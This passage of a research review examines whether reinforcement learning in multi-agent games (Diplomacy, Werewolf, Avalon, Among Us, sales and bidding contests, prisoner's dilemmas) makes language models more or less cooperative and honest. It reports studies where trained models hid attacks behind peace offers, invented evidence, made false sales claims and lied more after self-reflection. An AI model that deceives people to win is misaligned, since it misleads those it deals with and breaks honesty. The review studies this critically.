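Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, did change a language model's weights, for the version of the game without messages. The difficulty there is the number of options: a player may control up to 34 units with about 26 possible orders each. DipLLM chooses one unit's order at a time and takes the earlier orders into account. Its training target is

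π(a) ∝ exp(β log τ(a) + Q(a)),

where τ again imitates human play. With β = 1 this is the rule derived above with λ = 1, and a larger β gives human habits more weight. An older agent played games, a search algorithm estimated the value of its moves, and the language model learned to reproduce the good ones. This is closer to weighted imitation than to a model learning from its own games.

Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM beat Cicero at this version with 1.5% as much training data, although they had to estimate Cicero's data from its hardware use. They also prove that the target leads to approximately unbeatable play in two-player zero-sum games, but the proof doesn't cover alliances. Without messages, the agent has no promises to keep or break, so one would have to judge its cooperation from its moves, such as by how often it supports a neighbor's units and how often it attacks soon afterwards.

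In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from human games, including discussing moves, building rapport, reassuring and apologizing. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centers in the same year, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation for apologizing was 0.18, so Cicero's habit of apologizing resembles something successful players do. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the gains, because players in strong positions may have more to discuss.

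They also found that language models negotiate in a different style from people, and that fine-tuning on human messages brings the styles closer. This is useful for building a reference policy, but style is a poor measure of cooperation because a reassuring message is classified as reassurance whether the sender then defends or invades the recipient.

### A large model trained with messages and no penalty

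Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to a direct test. They trained Qwen3-235B-A22B to play Diplomacy with messages, using GRPO without a divergence penalty. This model is far larger than those in the experiments on greedy play. It received 1 point for each supply center it gained, minus 1 for each it lost, plus a small bonus for being ahead of its starting position and 0.02 points for every message it sent while players were planning moves.

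Games lasted only ten phases, at most a little over three game years. A betrayed ally therefore had little time to retaliate, and the reward favored taking centers early. If individual rewards make a model treacherous when it isn't tied to a reference, the treachery should appear in these games.

Yan and colleagues had language models summarize games from a successful training run and propose how the agent's behavior had changed. One proposal was that it increasingly offered peace to hide a coming attack. To test such proposals, the researchers showed judges pairs of short excerpts and asked which came from later in training. Human judges were 23 percentage points less accurate with the claim about deception than without it. A similar claim, that the agent proposed pacts while planning aggression, gave automated judges no statistically significant help.

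This doesn't show that deception stayed constant. Each excerpt was only about 250 tokens long, and a reader needs to see both the promise and the later move to recognize a betrayal. The human judges also saw only five pairs of excerpts for each claim. They did better when told that the agent increasingly issued ultimatums or built coalitions against a common enemy, both of which a reader can recognize in a short excerpt. Coalition-building is cooperation with one player against another, so even a reliable increase in it would not show that the model had become more or less cooperative overall.

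The bonus for messages taught the agent to send duplicates, and the agent also began writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no bonus. Counting friendly messages would therefore have been a misleading measure of its willingness to cooperate. Yan and colleagues do not report how often the agent kept its agreements or what would have happened in a run with a penalty. The model did not improve in a second training run because it never learned to use the command that ends a phase.

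### Changing the rules so that cooperation counts

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the game so that all players can gain at once. Each winter, a player receives points equal to its supply centers minus its military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no declared winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

A power with five centers and five units earns nothing in a year, while one with five centers and a single unit earns 4 points. Together, the seven powers earn 34 points a year if they hold all 34 centers and disband every unit, but none if they keep as many units as centers. Joint welfare now depends on how the players treat one another, but players are still tempted to defect because a player who disarms becomes easier to invade.

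For a simplified map with at least six players, Mukobi and colleagues prove that mutual disarmament can be a Nash equilibrium if the other players jointly punish anyone who rearms. Disarming earlier leaves everyone better off, but it also leaves more time for an attack, so the players need to coordinate their punishment.

They measure welfare by multiplying the players' average yearly points instead of adding them. Scores of 5 and 5 have the same sum as scores of 9 and 1, but the products are 25 and 9, so the measure favors outcomes in which no player does very badly. They measure exploitability separately, by replacing one or two players with agents designed to take advantage of the others.

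The best models of 2023, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, achieved high welfare by disarming together, but most of the agents were highly exploitable. Agents also captured fewer centers from each other under the new rules than in standard Diplomacy. The amount of conflict in a game is therefore not a fixed trait of the model, although the prompts changed along with the rules, so the rules alone may not explain the difference. The models were frozen, so these results are a baseline for training experiments and don't show the effect of training.

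Standard Diplomacy has a large record of human play to build a reference policy from, but its scores can't measure joint gains. Welfare Diplomacy's scores can, but Mukobi and colleagues point out that it has no community of skilled human players to imitate. Researchers could instead use the starting model as the reference and train it with several strengths of penalty for departing from that reference, including none. If the penalty preserved only unconditional disarmament, welfare would stay high when copies of the model played each other, but an exploiter would still gain. If it also preserved the readiness to punish, the exploiter's gains should fall.

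## Social deduction: whether training to win teaches deception

In Diplomacy, any player can become an ally or an enemy, so it is hard to say in advance which lies a player will need to tell. This is easier in hidden-role games, also called social deduction games, which secretly divide the players into teams. One team can win only by deceiving the other, whose members usually gain from telling each other the truth. Training a model to win these games could make it a better teammate and better at judging who is lying, but it could also teach it to say whatever persuades, even to players on its own side.

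### One round of Werewolf

Suppose six people play Werewolf. Anna and Ben are werewolves and know each other's role. Carla, David, Emma and Finn are villagers, and each knows only their own role. At night, the werewolves secretly choose Carla as their victim. In the morning, the five survivors discuss who the werewolves might be and vote to remove one player. The villagers win if they remove both werewolves. The werewolves win as soon as the villagers no longer outnumber them.

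If the vote removes David, two villagers and two werewolves remain, and the werewolves win. If it removes Ben, the three villagers have only Anna left to find. Anna and Ben will vote together, so all three villagers must name the same werewolf to outvote them.

Ben is a werewolf, so when Emma asks him whether he is one, he has to lie or be voted out. Emma has no such reason to lie, because David and Finn win or lose with her, and accurate information helps them vote correctly. The game is zero-sum between the teams and fully cooperative within each team, so Ben's lies don't show how he would behave where both sides could gain. But if Emma claims to have seen something she didn't, she is lying even though the truth might also have worked.

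Good players may also need to hide information. In Avalon, players propose and vote on teams for a series of missions, while evil players try to join the teams and make the missions fail. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil. If the good side completes its missions, an evil player called the Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin, so Merlin must help without revealing how much he knows. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes falsifying a claim, hiding information and speaking in a way that invites a wrong belief. Hiding information can be enough for Merlin, but a werewolf who is asked a direct question has to make a false claim.

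### What a win-or-lose reward teaches

Researchers have trained language-model agents to play Werewolf with reinforcement learning since at least 2024, when Xu, Yu and colleagues published *Language agents with reinforcement learning for strategic play in the werewolf game*. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, covers six games: Werewolf, One Night Werewolf, Avalon, Secret Hitler, Spyfall and Deception: Murder in Hong Kong. Its models are small and open, with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

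In the first experiments, the trained model played one seat and frozen language models played the others. The model took different roles in different games. It received 1 point if its side won and 0 otherwise, so its average reward was its win rate.

Training on this reward was unstable. In Werewolf, the win rate peaked at about 88% but ended at about 38%. In Avalon, it rose from 23% to 39% but averaged only 25% over the run, and in One Night Werewolf it ended near where it began. The model did best in Secret Hitler, where it won about 63% of games at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the elections and policies in that game provide clearer evidence about who is on which team.

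Wins are a poor guide to the quality of individual messages. Suppose the model wins two of eight games in a group. With the common form of GRPO, which the study uses, every word it wrote in the two wins gets an advantage of about +1.73, and every word in the six losses gets about −0.58. Training therefore discourages a correct deduction in a lost game and reinforces a pointless lie in a won game. The reward doesn't depend on whether messages are true, whereas Cicero used separate filters to keep its messages consistent with its plans.

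One role, Avalon's Assassin, did improve steadily when rewarded only for winning. As Zhang and colleagues trained a model in that role alone, it began to write less, giving short, agreeable replies during the missions and concentrating on identifying Merlin at the end. Training to win thus taught an evil player to read the others and keep quiet, since elaborate lies would have gained it little.

### Reading players and steering votes

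Zhang and colleagues got more reliable results when they rewarded specific skills. To train what they call social reading, they showed models part of a game and rewarded correct guesses about hidden roles. The table shows scores early and late in training. The Avalon figures are the share of players the model assigned to the right team, and the Werewolf figures measure how well its list of suspects matches the true werewolves.

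| Model | Avalon | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.46 → 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.33 → 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | no final result | 0.29 → 0.38 |

The missing figure shows how unfinished the preprint is. In early Avalon runs with DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on evil players traded off against accuracy on good players. Zhang and colleagues are repeating the run with a different reward and call the current curve a "placeholder".

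A standard five-player game of Avalon has three good players and two evil ones, so a model that labelled every player good would score 0.60. Qwen2.5-7B started at about that level. Training raised its accuracy from 0.58 to 0.71 for guesses made after the first mission, and from 0.41 to 0.80 for guesses made after the third. The larger gain after the third mission shows that the model learned to use evidence. This training rewards only the guess, so it does not reward lying.

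Training small language models to influence other players can teach them to deceive, though some learn to do so much better than others. In One Night Werewolf, the models played the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf wins. The Minion picked an innocent player and earned reward when the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. The share of votes that hit the chosen target rose by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B and 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 2.1% for Qwen3-4B. The models learned to mislead because the rules of the game required it and the training rewarded it.

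In Avalon, the other players voted on a proposed team, read one message from the trained model and voted again. An honest message earned the same reward as a misleading one if it moved the same votes. All five models got better at moving the vote in the intended direction, with gains between 10.6% and 21.3%, but not necessarily through deception.

### Training a whole team

To test teamwork, Zhang and colleagues had one model play every seat on one side and trained it on complete games. They rewarded the model for guessing roles correctly, influencing the group's decisions and helpful events such as voting out a werewolf. They penalized it for malformed replies and for revealing secret information in public. The win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from about 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon.

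The reward did not include the final win, and Zhang and colleagues treat winning as an independent check. It is only partly independent, because the villagers win by voting out werewolves, which training already rewarded.

The team then played nine-player Werewolf against wolves run by nine models, which Zhang and colleagues describe as new to the team. It won 72% to 96% of 100 games against each model. But all the villagers were copies of one trained model and the wolves were a different model, so the villagers could have recognized wolves partly by their writing style. Mixing untrained models into the village would show how much of the teamwork depends on writing style.

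An experiment that changed only the prompts suggests that persuasion helps a team only when its members know whom to accuse. Zhang and colleagues asked untrained models playing villagers to plan how their messages would affect other players. Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 21% to 12%, but it rose to 34% when the prompt also asked the model to state its beliefs about hidden roles.

Blinded raters also scored the trained team's games higher, at an average of 2.52 out of 5 compared with 1.43 before training. The preprint attributes all the ratings to invited people, but it also describes a check for overlap between its "scalable evaluator" and the opponent Qwen3.7-Plus, which suggests that a model supplied some of them. The raters had to consider whether players' public statements matched their private beliefs, but the preprint gives no separate score for that and no count of false statements.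 The better teamwork therefore doesn't show whether the villagers told each other the truth. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding influence could produce manipulation, and they recommend constraints such as truthfulness and consent.

### Teammates who invent evidence

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what honest players say. They used a simplified version of the video game Among Us, in which four crewmates do tasks in a set of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, everyone talks and then votes. Unlike in Werewolf, players see who enters and leaves a room, so a statement can be checked against what happened.

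They trained RWKV, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in two skills:

- For listening, the program asked each crewmate after every message whom it suspected, and training raised the probability of the true imposter.
- For speaking, a crewmate earned reward equal to the change in the living crewmates' combined belief in the true imposter.

Suppose three crewmates put the chance that Green is the imposter at 20%, 30% and 40%. After a message, they put it at 50%, 60% and 40%. If Green is the imposter, the reward for the message is the increase in the total, 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6.

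The untrained model won less than 20% of games. Training with both skills led to twice as many wins as training on game rewards alone, and most of the gain came from listening. Sarkar and colleagues then trained imposters to lower the crewmates' belief in the truth, and retrained the crewmates against them. The crewmates still won between 51% and 56% of games.

The trained crewmates accused players by name and cited observations, such as someone leaving the room with the body. Sometimes they made the observations up. The speaking reward could encourage this. If Green is guilty, a true sighting and an invented one each earn 0.6 when they persuade equally well. Crewmates are penalized for casting suspicion on the wrong player, but not for giving false evidence against the guilty one.

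This is the clearest case in a hidden-role game of lying where honesty would also have worked, but it doesn't prove that training caused the lying. Sarkar and colleagues say that a model this small may simply fail to recall what it saw, and they don't compare the rate of false statements before and after training. The untrained model also invented things, often unrelated to the game. And if trained crewmates regularly say "I saw Green leaving" when they merely suspect Green, their teammates may learn to read it as an accusation, though an outsider who took it literally would still be misled.

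Conventions of this kind caused more obvious trouble in early runs. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes agreed to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, who was always the imposter. They won nearly every game this way until an imposter learned to stay silent too. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate frozen, so that it did not learn with the others. Zhang and colleagues did not include an unfamiliar teammate of this kind among their trained villagers in their final tests.

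Newer results suggest that training on hidden-role games can also reduce outright lying. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), players on the majority side cited specific evidence in 11% of speeches before training and 17% after, in the games they trained on. On AI-LieDar, a separate test in which telling the truth conflicts with an agent's goal, the share of dialogues with outright falsification fell from 62% to 47%. But the trained agents also came to prefer accusations that the record of the game could not refute. Some of the drop in falsification may therefore reflect a shift from statements that others can disprove to vaguer ways of misleading them.

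### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition that, unlike hidden-role games, doesn't require anyone to lie. Their models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay truthful. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

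Like the filtered behavior cloning used by Liao and colleagues, this method trains models only to imitate successes. It can still reinforce false claims, since the audience knows only what the message contains. The table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o judged to misrepresent the facts, on items the models hadn't trained on.

| Task | Model | Before | Trained on winners | Also trained on audience thoughts |
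|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3-8B | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections | Qwen3-8B | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media | Qwen3-8B | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another, in a post about a bombing, changed the death toll from "at least 78" to 80. Disinformation increased most in Qwen's posts, from about 17 to 49 messages in 1,024. The trained version beat the original in 57.5% of direct contests.

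Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competing for attention doesn't always make posts less truthful. Winning and lying were also only weakly linked in the sales task. The number of Qwen's pitches that contained misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 15 in 1,024, but the new pitches won only 50.08% of contests against the old ones.

El and Zou's summary makes the link between competitive gains and deception look more consistent than it is in their data. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. With the method that raised sales by 6.3 points, Llama's misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, or one or two extra pitches in 1,024. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

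The experiment is still relevant to honesty, because a truthful pitch was always possible and the prompt asked for one. People who compared Llama's sales pitches preferred the trained version in 56.2% of cases, so training made the pitches more persuasive to people as well as to simulated customers. Any fine-tuning might make a model less careful, so testing whether selecting for popularity caused the false claims would also require training a model on randomly chosen pitches. Other experiments had similar results to El and Zou's. Wang and colleagues' car sellers made more false claims after training for sales, and the small Qwen model in Trust-and-Split learned to misstate the rules to its opponent, although neither role required lying.

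### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Agents can also adapt to competition without changes to their weights. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile with its true costs and abilities. A client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the bidders' statements and chose a winner. A second copy of GPT-4o compared the statements with the profiles. After a session, the agent reflected on the result and rewrote its instructions once.

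When the prompt didn't mention deception, reflection mostly added to deception that was already there. Depending on the model, 84% to 94% of sessions contained a falsehood before reflection, and 90% to 98% did afterwards. The share of turns with a falsehood rose more clearly, from between 36% and 64% to between 48% and 78%. Every model also won more often after reflection.

Such a high starting level is not unusual when a game rewards deception. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game designed to elicit deception, in which frontier models deceived at an average rate of 73%, with rates for individual models ranging from 6% to 100%. Six of the eight models deceived less when the other players knew that someone among them had private information. Training cannot raise the rate much in models that already deceive this often, so researchers have to measure how often models deceive before training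 and how suspicious the other players are.

The reported rises in winning and deception in the bidding contests are hard to interpret because the figures from before reflection are inconsistent. Those figures come from single-message contests in which the client had to pick one of two bidders. The two sides' win rates should therefore add up to 100%, but the published rates add up to only about 10%. Each session also had a single turn, so the share of sessions with a falsehood should equal the share of turns with one. For GPT-5, the figures are 94% of sessions and 64% of turns.

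Ying and colleagues conclude that deception spreads even where honesty remains viable, but their published example gives an honest bidder little chance of winning. A client wants a website for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500. The client is instructed to consider whether the bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements, and neither bidder can truthfully make that promise.

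Some agents received advice to win honestly, and Gemini won every contract with that advice. Gemini and Kimi made false claims in fewer turns when advised this way, but they averaged more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents without the advice. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a truthful bidder would do.

It also leaves out one of the main reasons to be honest in business, that clients find out about lies. Suppose a truthful bidder wins 40% of contracts and a lying one 60%, but a client never rehires a bidder that lied. Over two contracts with the same client, the liar wins slightly more on average, 0.84 contracts to 0.80. Over three, the truthful bidder wins more, 1.20 to 0.94. Ying and colleagues warned their honest agents that being caught would ruin their reputation, but no client in the experiment ever learned who had lied.

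## Whether the change carries over to other games and to deployed agents

In a study by Wang, Cai and colleagues, training models to sell cars led them to make more false claims on sales calls, but it is less clear whether they would do so elsewhere. The same doubt applies to greedy play, reciprocity and every other habit that models learn in games, since each could be a general disposition or a policy for one game. The self-play studies with the broadest tests of transfer mostly measured reasoning. The study with the most striking transfer of cooperation trained its models by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

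### Three grades of transfer

Suppose a model has learned to choose B, the defecting action, in the prisoner's dilemma. The narrowest kind of transfer is to the same game with new labels or a new story. A broader kind is to a different game, such as a stag hunt. The broadest is to an ordinary task with other agents and no payoff table. For example, two coding agents that work for different people might share a server with limited memory.

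The table shows how three lessons that fit the training equally well would lead to different behavior elsewhere. In this stag hunt, two players who hunt the stag get 4 points each. If one hunts hares instead, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

| What the model learned | Dilemma with A and B swapped | Stag hunt, partner sure to hunt the stag | Shared server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose B | Cooperates | Depends on the labels | No change |
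| Get as much as possible for itself | Defects | Hunts the stag | Takes memory that speeds up its own task |
| Get ahead of the other player | Defects | Hunts hares | Takes memory even if it gains nothing |

To show transfer to a reworded game, experimenters must give the starting and trained models the same new wording, and vary both the labels and the order of the actions. To show transfer to a different game, they must also include cases where the "cooperative" action helps nobody, because the utilitarian models of Tennant and colleagues kept choosing that action even when it lowered both players' scores. To show transfer to an ordinary task, they must record how the agent affects others, since an agent can do its own job well while hindering everyone else.

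### What a zero-sum reward leaves open

If a player scores x in a zero-sum game, its opponent scores −x. Suppose the player's reward also counts the opponent's score with weight λ. The reward is then

x + λ(−x) = (1 − λ)x.

This reward rises with x for every λ below 1, so a selfish player (λ = 0), a player who wants the largest possible lead (λ = −1) and a player who cares half as much about the opponent as about itself (λ = 0.5) would all rank the outcomes in the same order. The common form of GRPO divides by the spread of the returns, so all three rewards would produce identical updates. Winning at noughts and crosses therefore teaches a model nothing about how to treat a partner when both could gain.

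Some of the games in these studies would allow joint gains if their rules did not make them contests. For example, Wang, Luo and colleagues trained models on a negotiation in which two players trade five resources, which they value differently. The player whose inventory is worth more at the end wins. If the players start level, a trade that adds 10 to the value of Alice's inventory and 4 to Bob's makes Alice the winner, while one that adds 10 to hers and 12 to his makes her the loser. The second trade creates a joint gain of 22 instead of 14, but training teaches Alice to refuse it.

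### What the self-play studies tested

Four studies trained small Qwen models by self-play and then tested them on mathematics and other reasoning problems. *SPIRAL* (Liu and colleagues) used noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. *MARSHAL* replaced the negotiation game with a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used three conversational games, including the negotiation game from *SPIRAL*. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to generate 26 new zero-sum games based on the three in *SPIRAL*.

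The table shows average scores for the models with 4 billion parameters. The studies used different benchmarks and starting models, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Study | Number of benchmarks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 8 | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| *MARSHAL*, agents debating | 7 | 72.5 | 76.0 |
| *MARSHAL*, agents working together | 7 | 79.1 | 82.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 | 31.1 | 38.7 |
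| Li and colleagues | 13 | 45.5 | 64.9 |

The main results of the four studies do not include a cooperation rate or joint welfare in a mixed-motive game. The gains in reasoning therefore do not show whether the models became more or less willing to cooperate.

Liu and colleagues tested transfer to new games, but they scored those games by win rate. In Truth and Deception, game training raised their model's win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 49.6% to 84.0%. Part of that rise probably reflects basic competence, because an instruction-tuned model without the game training won 75.5%. In a dice game, the pretrained base model won 0.2% of games, the instruction-tuned model 97.6% and the game-trained model 99.8%, so nearly all of that gain could be basic competence.

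*MARSHAL* comes closest to testing transfer to ordinary work with other agents. Its models answered questions in two multi-agent systems, one where agents argue for opposing answers and another, AutoGen, where they work together. An analysis of failures in the debates found that errors such as ignoring another agent's input or drifting off the task fell by 11.5% after training. That is a useful improvement in teamwork, but agents in these tests had nothing to gain at another's expense.

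The paper attributes the good results in AutoGen to training in a cooperative game, but the model trained only on Kuhn poker, a competitive game, had the same average score there (81.5) as the model trained only on Hanabi. Competitive training also transferred to Hanabi. On the small version of the game, the model trained only on noughts and crosses scored 50.5, not far below the 55.6 scored by the model trained only on Hanabi. The models apparently learned a general skill in following rules and planning turns, which they can use with or against another player.

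Training can also destroy that skill. In *MARSHAL*, a model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert instead of by self-play scored zero in every other game, including Hanabi. It may have stopped producing legal moves. Counting only cooperative actions would have made this look like a complete loss of cooperation.

Wang and colleagues tried to solve a different problem, which is that a model stops learning from self-play once every game ends the same way. Their method detects this stagnation by comparing a fast-moving average of the results with a slow one and by measuring how varied the outcomes are. It then discourages the most common outcome and encourages rare ones. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average win rate in the negotiation game to 32.4%, compared with 20.7% for the best earlier method.

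The same correction could work against cooperation. In another game used by Wang and colleagues, two players bargain over a fixed sum, and an equal payoff counts as a draw. If both copies of the model learned to split the money equally every time, the method would classify this as stagnation and push the model away from it. Wang and colleagues did not set out to preserve agreements, so this is not a flaw in a competitive game. But a designer who used the method in a mixed-motive game would need to exempt stable cooperation from the correction.

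In the study by Li and colleagues, most of the transfer came from copying a stronger model's reasoning, and only a small part came from reinforcement learning. Training their model to imitate games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself raised its average score from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play reinforcement learning then added 2.4 points. Imitating Qwen3-32B on reasoning problems, without any games, raised the score to 60.8.

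### Better reasoning could change cooperation in either direction

Better reasoning may help a model work out that defection yields a higher payoff in a one-shot dilemma, and that retaliation makes defection a bad choice in a repeated one. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) reports that models trained with GRPO on textbook economics problems played games differently afterward, although the training involved no other players. The researchers conjecture that rewarding correct answers taught the models to reject dominated moves, which yield less than an alternative whatever the other players do, and to move toward equilibrium.

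Cooperation is a dominated move in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so if the conjecture is right, solving problems alone could make a model defect more there. In a repeated game, mutual cooperation can also be an equilibrium, and the same tendency would not determine whether the model cooperates. Because cooperation shifted in *CoopShift* during training without games, a fall in cooperation after self-play might also come from the reasoning practice rather than from the opponents.

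### Cooperation that models learned by imitation

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured cooperation itself in new settings. They trained Qwen3-14B on the Red-Black Game, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. Team members speak in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate (Black) or defect (Red). If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points are multiplied by three in one round, by five in another and by ten in a third.

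Hsing and colleagues used only supervised training. They fine-tuned Qwen on cooperative arguments that a larger model, Kimi-K2, wrote for simulated games, after removing examples that recommended retaliation. Their results therefore show how far a cooperative habit can spread once a model has it, but not whether reinforcement learning would produce or preserve one.

In the main tests, the opposing team always defected. In scenarios not used in training, an untrained team of five Qwen models cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. The rate rose to 62.2% with one trained member and to 95.6% with five. Against a constant defector, a team loses 150 points over the game if it always cooperates and 75 if it always defects. Always cooperating raises the two teams' combined score from −150 to 0, but the trained models achieve this by letting their opponents exploit them. They cooperate unconditionally, like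 models trained on summed scores, and nothing in the training encouraged reciprocity.

The results for one or two trained members are the most informative about influence, because three trained members hold a majority of the five votes and can decide the outcome without persuading anyone. When a single trained member could state its vote but not its reasons, the team cooperated in 38% of rounds instead of 62%, so the arguments seem to have mattered.

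Untrained models from other families also responded. One Llama-3.1-8B model trained in the same way raised cooperation in a team with four unmodified Llama models from 62.7% to 97.0%, entirely through conversation. Another model, trained to argue for defection, reduced a Llama team's cooperation from 62% to 13%. An operator who measures how cooperative a model is among its own copies may therefore get a poor estimate of how it behaves in a group with different models.

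As a control, Hsing and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on about 10,600 general reasoning problems. The zero-sum studies would need a similar control to support a claim about cooperation. A team of five of these models cooperated in 31% of rounds, barely more than the untrained team's 25%. But a team with one of them and four untrained models cooperated in 41%, a gain of 16 points, compared with 37 points from adding one cooperative model. Some of the 16-point gain may be noise, since each condition had ten games per scenario, but it suggests that a newcomer of any kind can change how much a group cooperates.

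### From a team game to a trading economy

Hsing and colleagues then moved the trained Qwen models to Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents search a grid for sugar and spice. Each agent needs both to survive but uses one faster than the other, so it benefits from trading. Two agents negotiate a trade, and then each decides whether to hand over what it promised. This decision is again a kind of prisoner's dilemma.

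In one population, all the agents used the trained model. In the other, none did. Both received instructions to act as exploiters.

| | Untrained population | Trained population |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Deaths from old age instead of starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average wealth at death | 47.5 | 144.6 |

The models had no training in Sugarscape, so this is good evidence of transfer to a different game, and the effect persisted even when instructions pushed against it. It is less clear how much of the effect came from willingness to keep promises, because an encounter can also fail when the agents never agree on a trade, and the completion rate doesn't distinguish this from a broken promise. The comparison also doesn't show that cooperation spread to untrained agents, because every agent in the successful population was trained.

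In another Sugarscape test, Hsing and colleagues examined whether cooperation spreads by mixing trained agents with an altruistic profile into a population of untrained agents with a neutral one. Trades between the two groups succeeded 76% to 83% of the time. Trades among neutral agents succeeded 34.8% of the time with no trained agents present, 34.5% when trained agents made up a fifth of the population and 38.2% when they made up half. Agents in Sugarscape meet in pairs, whereas a whole team hears each argument in the Red-Black Game. A good experience with one Sugarscape partner did little to improve the next encounter until trained agents were very common.

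Contributions by untrained agents in a public goods game also rose, from 58.5 when the group had no trained members to 65.8 with one and 73.4 with four. All these tests are games with explicit resources or points, so they do not show what the model would do on the shared server, where nobody has told it that it faces a dilemma.

### Agents that keep learning

Most of what researchers know about cooperation in commercial models comes from testing frozen ones, including the tests by Affonso and by Tewolde and colleagues. Such tests measure how a model behaves but can't identify which part of its training is responsible. The fall in cooperation across OpenAI's small models, for instance, could come from reasoning training, different data or practice with other agents. Researchers could attribute it to multi-agent reinforcement learning only if the developer disclosed which agents the model trained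 with and how it was rewarded, and ran the same cooperation tests on the versions before and after that stage.

The experiments on learning specify the reward and the partners, but most use small open models in short games. Liao and colleagues trained a commercial model, GPT-3.5, but only for one negotiation game. These experiments do not show whether multi-agent training has made any model that companies now deploy more or less cooperative.

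Learning experiments are still a better guide than frozen tests to which way an agent's behavior will change if its owner retrains it on its own interactions. Suppose the one-number policy from earlier plays the one-shot prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself and is rewarded for its own points. It needs about seven times as many updates to fall to 50% cooperation from 99% as from 90%. A frozen test would correctly identify the more cooperative model and might predict its behavior for some time. But both models end up defecting, whereas both would end up cooperating if the reward were the sum of both players' points.

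The prediction is reliable only to the extent that the experiment resembles the real training. A company might retrain a sales agent on customer ratings, completed sales and human reviewers' judgments, rather than on a single score like the points in a game. The agent would deal with people and other companies' agents. If they remember broken promises, the same selfish reward might favor keeping promises.

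Even without retraining, a test at one moment can mislead if the agent has a memory. The Sugarscape agents of Hsing and colleagues kept fixed weights but recorded their past trades and rewrote their own rules of conduct. Among neutral agents with no trained agents present, 49.7% of encounters led to a trade in the first 20 time steps, but only 17.9% did between steps 61 and 80. A short test at the start would therefore have overestimated how often later encounters led to a trade. Agents that completed five or fewer trades came to value cooperation less, while those that completed more than twenty came to value it more. However, a cooperative attitude may have led to successful trading as well as resulted from it, and some agents died, so the survivors may have differed from the starting population.

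### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive experiment would train many copies of one starting model and vary only the training signal and the partners. The starting model should already play the games competently, so that learning the rules isn't mistaken for a change in willingness to cooperate.

The experiment would combine each of three training signals with each of three sets of partners, giving nine conditions. The training signals would be the model's own points, the sum of both players' points, and the model's own points with the Advantage Alignment term. The partners would be copies of the model, a frozen partner that never retaliates, and a varied group that includes strategies that reciprocate. All conditions would use the same prompts, so that the instructions could not explain a difference in results between training signals.

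The tenth condition would be the single-agent control, in which the same algorithm trains the model on mathematics. The experimenters should match the number of updates and also compare versions whose replies diverge equally from the starting model's, because one kind of training may alter a model more than another. Suppose cooperation falls from 60% to 35% after game training and to 40% after mathematics. Only 5 points of the 25-point fall would then be due to the games.

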